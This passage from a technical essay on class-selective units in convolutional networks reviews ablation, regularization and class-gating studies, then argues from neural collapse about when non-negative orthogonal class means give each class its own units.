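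Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and added constants. Low-selectivity networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so training had done more than rotate or shift the same activations. Second, they searched each layer for the perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. This maximum, averaged over the layers, fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly.

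However, the maximum barely changed in the last two convolutional layers of both ResNets, the layers that matter most here. Class-selective directions still existed there, even though individual units had become less selective. In late layers, the extra term may therefore mostly have changed which directions carry the class information. It is still unclear whether removing that information from single units spread the evidence for each class.

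### Selective units in the first epoch

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective units that they can apparently do without. They followed a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. During the first epoch, selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's modules, each a stack of several layers. It fell again within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

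One experiment compared removing units in order of selectivity, most selective first, with removing them in random order. In the first three modules, removing selective units did less harm than removing random ones, though it did more harm early in training than later. In the last module, removing selective units did more harm than random removal throughout training. An average over the whole network would hide this difference, so selective units in a late layer may matter even if selective units in general don't.

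The researchers then used the same kind of loss term as Leavitt and Morcos to suppress selectivity in the first three modules. Suppressing it from the start of training did lasting damage to accuracy, but starting after one to five epochs had almost no effect, even with an equally strong penalty. When they suppressed selectivity only for the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. Encouraging extra selectivity during the first four epochs also lowered accuracy.

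Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network is nearly linear early in training, so selective units in its early layers provide a crude shortcut to the right class. In support, they found that activations in early and late modules were much more similar during the first epochs than afterwards. By this account, selective units in the early layers of a finished network are mostly left over from the start of training. The network still uses those in the last module, but the ablations measured accuracy over all classes, so they can't show how many units it needs to recognize any one class.

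### Giving each class its own units

Another approach is to divide the units among the classes. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for the last convolutional layer in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. They gave each filter a gate between 0 and 1 for every class. In some epochs, they multiplied each filter's output by its gate for the image's correct class, so a photograph of a cat passed only through the filters assigned to cats. In other epochs, they trained the network normally. They trained the gates too, with a penalty for leaving too many open, and removed them from the finished network.

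In a gated network, the correct label determines which filters stay on, so the readout can learn to predict "cat" whenever only cat filters are active, whatever they detect. But the same readout also has to work without the gates, which is possible only if the cat filters respond fairly weakly to other images. This requirement presumably makes the filters specific to a class.

On CIFAR-10, every filter ended up with one class, an average of 6.4 of the 64 filters per class. Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% after ordinary training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 67.8% with this method and 69.8% without it. Its last layer has only 512 filters for 1,000 classes, and by my calculation its gate values add up to about 820, which is less than one fully open gate per class on average.

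So assigning filters to particular classes need not reduce accuracy much, although Leavitt and Morcos found that raising selectivity always did. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied their loss term only to the last three layers. A more likely reason is that in Liang and colleagues' method, training determines how many filters each class gets and which classes share a filter.

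Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, went further and assigned every unit in every learned layer to a class before training. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers of 1,280 filters each, 128 per class. At every position, the network keeps only the eight strongest responses in each class's group. The score for a class is the mean squared activity of its remaining units, summed over the three layers, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

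The network learns without backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight affects the loss. When it misclassifies an image, or gets it right by too small a margin, it strengthens the connections from active inputs to active units of the correct class and weakens the corresponding connections to units of the highest-scoring wrong class. Accuracy averaged 80.7% on CIFAR-10 over four runs. A fully connected version reached 98.2% on handwritten digits.

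In the last layer, the evidence for each class is separate by design. Zeroing that layer's group of cat filters would remove its contribution to the cat score and leave every other class's score unchanged. In earlier layers the evidence is not fully separate, because each filter receives input from the filters of all classes in the layer before. Classifying from the last layer's activity alone lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.0%.

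Giving each class its own filters doesn't necessarily concentrate its evidence in a few of them. Each class has 128 filters in the last layer, and Loverich didn't remove any to find out how many matter. The 11-point gap from Liang and colleagues' networks also can't be attributed to the class assignments, because the architecture and learning method differ too. Loverich cites Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward, which learns its features without labels and therefore without assigning them to classes. It reached 80.75% on CIFAR-10 with a separately trained linear classifier, so the assignments may lower accuracy only slightly, but that wasn't a controlled comparison either.

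### When geometry separates the classes

Under certain conditions, a network would give each class its own units without any gates or assignments. Suppose that all activations in a layer are zero or positive, as they are after the step that removes negative values. Let m and m′ be the lists of mean activations for two classes, and suppose these are orthogonal, meaning that m · m′ = 0. Then

m₁m′₁ + m₂m′₂ + … + mₙm′ₙ = 0

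and, since no term can be negative, every term must be zero.

If all the class means are orthogonal and activations are non-negative, no unit has a positive mean for more than one class. A non-negative activation that averages zero over a class is zero on every image of that class, so each unit responds to images of at most one class.

If two classes' lists of mean activations are nearly orthogonal, the classes use nearly separate sets of units. For example, if both lists have length 1 and m · m′ = 0.1, the two classes share at most 10% of their squared mean activation, because the smaller of mᵢ² and m′ᵢ² is never greater than mᵢm′ᵢ.

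The argument doesn't determine how large each set is. A vector of means with Euclidean length 1 could consist of one unit with a mean of 1, or 100 units with a mean of 0.1 each. Dividing n units among C classes gives each class at most n/C units on average, or about 205 for ten classes in a layer of 2,048 units.

The argument depends on orthogonal class means, and research on neural collapse gives some reason to expect them. Neural collapse appears late in training, after a network classifies its training images correctly. The last-layer activations for each class converge on the class mean, and the class means become symmetrically arranged. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) established the pattern across several architectures and datasets with classes of equal size.

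But the symmetry in that study concerns centred means, from which the researchers had subtracted the average over all classes. Subtracting the average from orthogonal means of equal length does produce the arrangement they found, in which every pair of centred means has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The reverse doesn't follow. Here are four classes and three units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
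| Class A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Class C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Class D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit's activation averages 0.5 across the classes. After this average is subtracted, the means of every pair of classes have a cosine of −1/3, as neural collapse requires, even though every unit responds to two classes. Evidence about centred class means therefore can't show that classes have separate units.

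In *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) examined the class means without centring them. They trained ResNets with a contrastive loss, which makes activations similar for images of the same class and dissimilar for images of different classes. They also set negative values in the final layer to zero and scaled each image's activations to length 1. The class means approached orthogonality on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, even when some classes had 100 times as many training images as others.

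They also proved that, if the layer has at least as many units as there are classes, the loss is lowest exactly when each class collapses to a single point and the points are orthogonal. The dot product of two non-negative lists can't be less than zero, so two classes are as dissimilar as possible when their product is zero. Without the restriction to non-negative values, minimizing the loss would push the products below zero and produce the usual centred arrangement.

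This confirms the premise for networks trained with that loss. Most classifiers in the ablation studies used cross-entropy, for which Kini and colleagues don't show the same result. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that class means become orthogonal in two-layer networks, but only when the input data already separate the classes in a particular way. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, and the angle between class means grew steadily with depth. So if classes separate into different units, they should do so most clearly in the last layers.

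An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is probably far from complete separation. If its class means were orthogonal, each of the 1,000 classes would have about two of the 2,048 last-layer units to itself on average. A random fifth of the layer would then miss every unit of at least 63% of the classes. A linear probe could not distinguish images of those classes, because all their sampled activations would be zero, so its accuracy could hardly exceed 37%. But Nanda and colleagues found that probes on small random subsets of the layer worked well on ImageNet, so many classes must activate the same units.
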